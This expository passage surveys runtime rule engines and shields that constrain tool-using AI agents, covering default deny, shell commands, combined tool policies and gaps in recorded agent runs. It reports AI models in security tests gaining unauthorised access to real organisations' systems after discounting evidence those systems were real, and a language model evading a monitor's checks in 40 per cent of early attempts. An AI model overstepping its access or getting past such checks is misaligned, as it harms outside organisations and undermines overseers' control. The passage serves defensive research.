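Default deny carries over to rule engines. An engine that refuses every call to a new tool preserves the old guarantee, as long as the new tool does not change what the old tools do.

However, an engine blocks calls that no rule covers only if it is set up to do so. Palumbo and colleagues let the designer choose what happens to these calls. Yu and colleagues' engine blocks a call only when a rule forbids it, so a new tool that no rule covers runs unchecked.

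Default deny also fails if the engine identifies tools by name and a server changes what a tool does without renaming it, which is the software equivalent of replacing an actuator. To prevent this failure, the engine would have to treat each new version as a new tool.

Removing a tool can weaken the rules an agent follows. When Yu and colleagues' engine loads its rules for customer service, it drops any rule whose condition no available tool can satisfy, because that rule would permanently block the calls it governs. The paper does not discuss removing tools later, but the risk follows from this step. Suppose a company removes the tools that identify customers. Keeping the requirement to identify customers would make the agent safe but useless. The engine would instead drop the requirement the next time it loads its rules, and the agent could then change an order for anyone.

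### Why rule engines seldom look ahead

To look ahead, a shield needs a model of what every action does, and few tools come with one. Most rule engines therefore evaluate the current call based on what has already happened.

For many rules this is enough. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, give the example of an agent that reads confidential salary data and then tries to upload a file to an outside service. Their engine permits the first call, blocks the second and ends the session. The agent cannot finish its task, but it has broken no rule. Refusing all further calls always satisfies a rule that only forbids actions, much as a full stop is always safe for Althoff and colleagues' robots.

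This reasoning fails when doing nothing is dangerous. Suppose a laboratory agent switches on a heater with one tool and must switch it off with another within ten minutes. If the engine ends the session in between, the heater stays on. To prevent this, before permitting the first call the engine would have to check that the second will still be possible. It would need a model of the heater, as the tank's shield needs a model of the valve.

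Yu and colleagues note that two rules may each pass their checks even though each blocks the tool needed to satisfy the other. A shield's backward computation would find this dead end, but checking the rules one at a time does not.

### Why a shell is more than one new tool

Suppose an agent has separate tools for reading, writing and deleting files, and a rule requires the user's approval before any call to the deletion tool. If the agent gains a tool that renames files, the designer has one new effect to consider and can write a rule for it.

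A command shell is a much bigger change. It accepts any command the operating system can run, so a single call can read, copy and delete files and contact other computers. The engine still guarantees that the agent never calls the deletion tool without approval, but the agent can now also delete files through the shell. The engine therefore no longer guarantees what the user wanted, which is that no file is deleted without approval. The designer has to write rules for the shell and also reconsider every old rule that was meant to control an effect.

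Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Tether*. They point out that earlier engines assume structured calls with known effects and with targets that appear in the arguments. The effects of a shell command, however, are often hard to predict from its text. Their system runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back its network requests and records what it does. It then translates the recorded effects into eleven kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying and uploading, and checks them against the rules. If the rules permit every action, the system applies the changes and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

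The rules depend on where data came from. In the paper's example, an agent may upload a status report but not a confidential inventory. Once a command copies the inventory into the report, the engine blocks the same upload command that it allowed earlier.

Sistla and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to prove seven properties of their rules, including that secret data never reach a host outside the local network. The proofs cover every permitted sequence of abstract actions, however long, so they come closest of these results to a shield's guarantee.

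The proofs refer to abstract actions rather than particular programs, so they still hold when a new program is installed, as long as the system translates that program's effects correctly. The proofs do not cover this translation, and testing showed that it was incomplete at first. A language model told to get past the checks succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts against an early version and in none after two rounds of repairs.

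On recorded runs from two coding-agent benchmarks, the system stopped all 344 attacks within its scope and interrupted 4.7 per cent of harmless runs. A monitor that used a language model and the same rules caught 89.2 per cent of the attacks and interrupted 3.5 per cent of harmless runs.

The system does not yet model database queries or processes that continue in the background, though it can block them entirely. Blocking them applies default deny to effects instead of tools. The system also cannot detect harmful code in a file that the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2 per cent of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1 per cent in the other require a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make.

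Trying a command first also requires a copy that the system can discard. This works for files but not for a robotic arm, because its movements cannot be undone.

### Combining declared policies

Two tools that are acceptable separately can cause harm together, for example if one reads internal documents and the other sends data to outside servers. Schneider and colleagues therefore give each tool a policy with several items, including how sensitive its data may be and whether it can send data out. Before a session starts, a program combines the policies of all the requested tools by taking the strictest value for each item.

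Adding a tool can therefore only tighten the combined policy. Schneider and colleagues conclude that a reviewer needs to assess only the new tool. However, many sets of tools become unusable. With 16 policies, the default mode rejected 79.2 per cent of pairs and 95.5 per cent of triples.

The result also depends on whether the declared policies are accurate. The paper's catalogue lists the shell as internal-only, meaning it sends nothing out. If a real shell can open network connections, the combined policy is still the strictest of the declared ones, but the shell's declaration is false. In the paper's more permissive mode, the program would then allow this shell in the same session as a tool that reads confidential files.

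### What the recorded runs leave out

AI researchers have published tens of thousands of recorded agent runs. Such recordings could in principle supply the missing model of what tools do, but the published ones lack much of the information a shield would need.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed runs from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of multi-call attacks in which each call looks harmless on its own. They checked the runs against five general rules, each requiring approval or a similar step before a certain kind of risky action, such as deleting something or sending money.

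| Recorded runs | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

The many false alarms arose because none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval, so a rule that allowed deletion only after approval flagged every deletion. Better record-keeping would not have helped, because the user sends only one message, at the start of each run. In τ-bench, where agents hold longer conversations with customers, 52.5 per cent of 1,980 runs contained an approval before the agent changed anything.

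Rules that use more of the history can be more precise. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, flagging every transfer caught 79.2 per cent of successful attacks but also flagged 44 per cent of harmless runs. Flagging only transfers to payees absent from earlier account data caught 70 per cent and flagged 24 per cent. There were only 25 harmless banking runs, but Kekatos and colleagues found the same pattern when they pooled 700 such runs from many models.

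For a shield, other gaps in the recorded data matter more. The recordings from AgentDojo, STAC and a third benchmark contained no timestamps, no structured description of the system's state and no indication whether an action could be undone. Without a record of states, nobody can estimate how likely a call is to lead from one state to another. Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for each event, including the time, any approval and the state before and after. None of these fields covers whether an action can be undone. A proof that relies on a way back would also require that information.

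### A test that was not sealed off

Knowing which commands an agent can give does not guarantee safety if the designer is wrong about what those commands can reach. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. In September it added a fourth case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

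The tests were supposed to run in a simulation, and the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the simulation connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew. The models could give the commands the testers expected, but those commands had effects the testers had assumed were impossible.

The same assumption had justified running the models without the released versions' safeguards. Nothing raised an alarm when the assumption failed, as with a shield in its paradise state. The earliest case dates from January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August while searching old records.

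Anthropic attributes the incidents both to the misconfiguration and to the models' behavior. It found that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. But it believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, and that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Designers of shields and rule engines can likewise test, before the agent starts, whether the effects their model excludes are really impossible.
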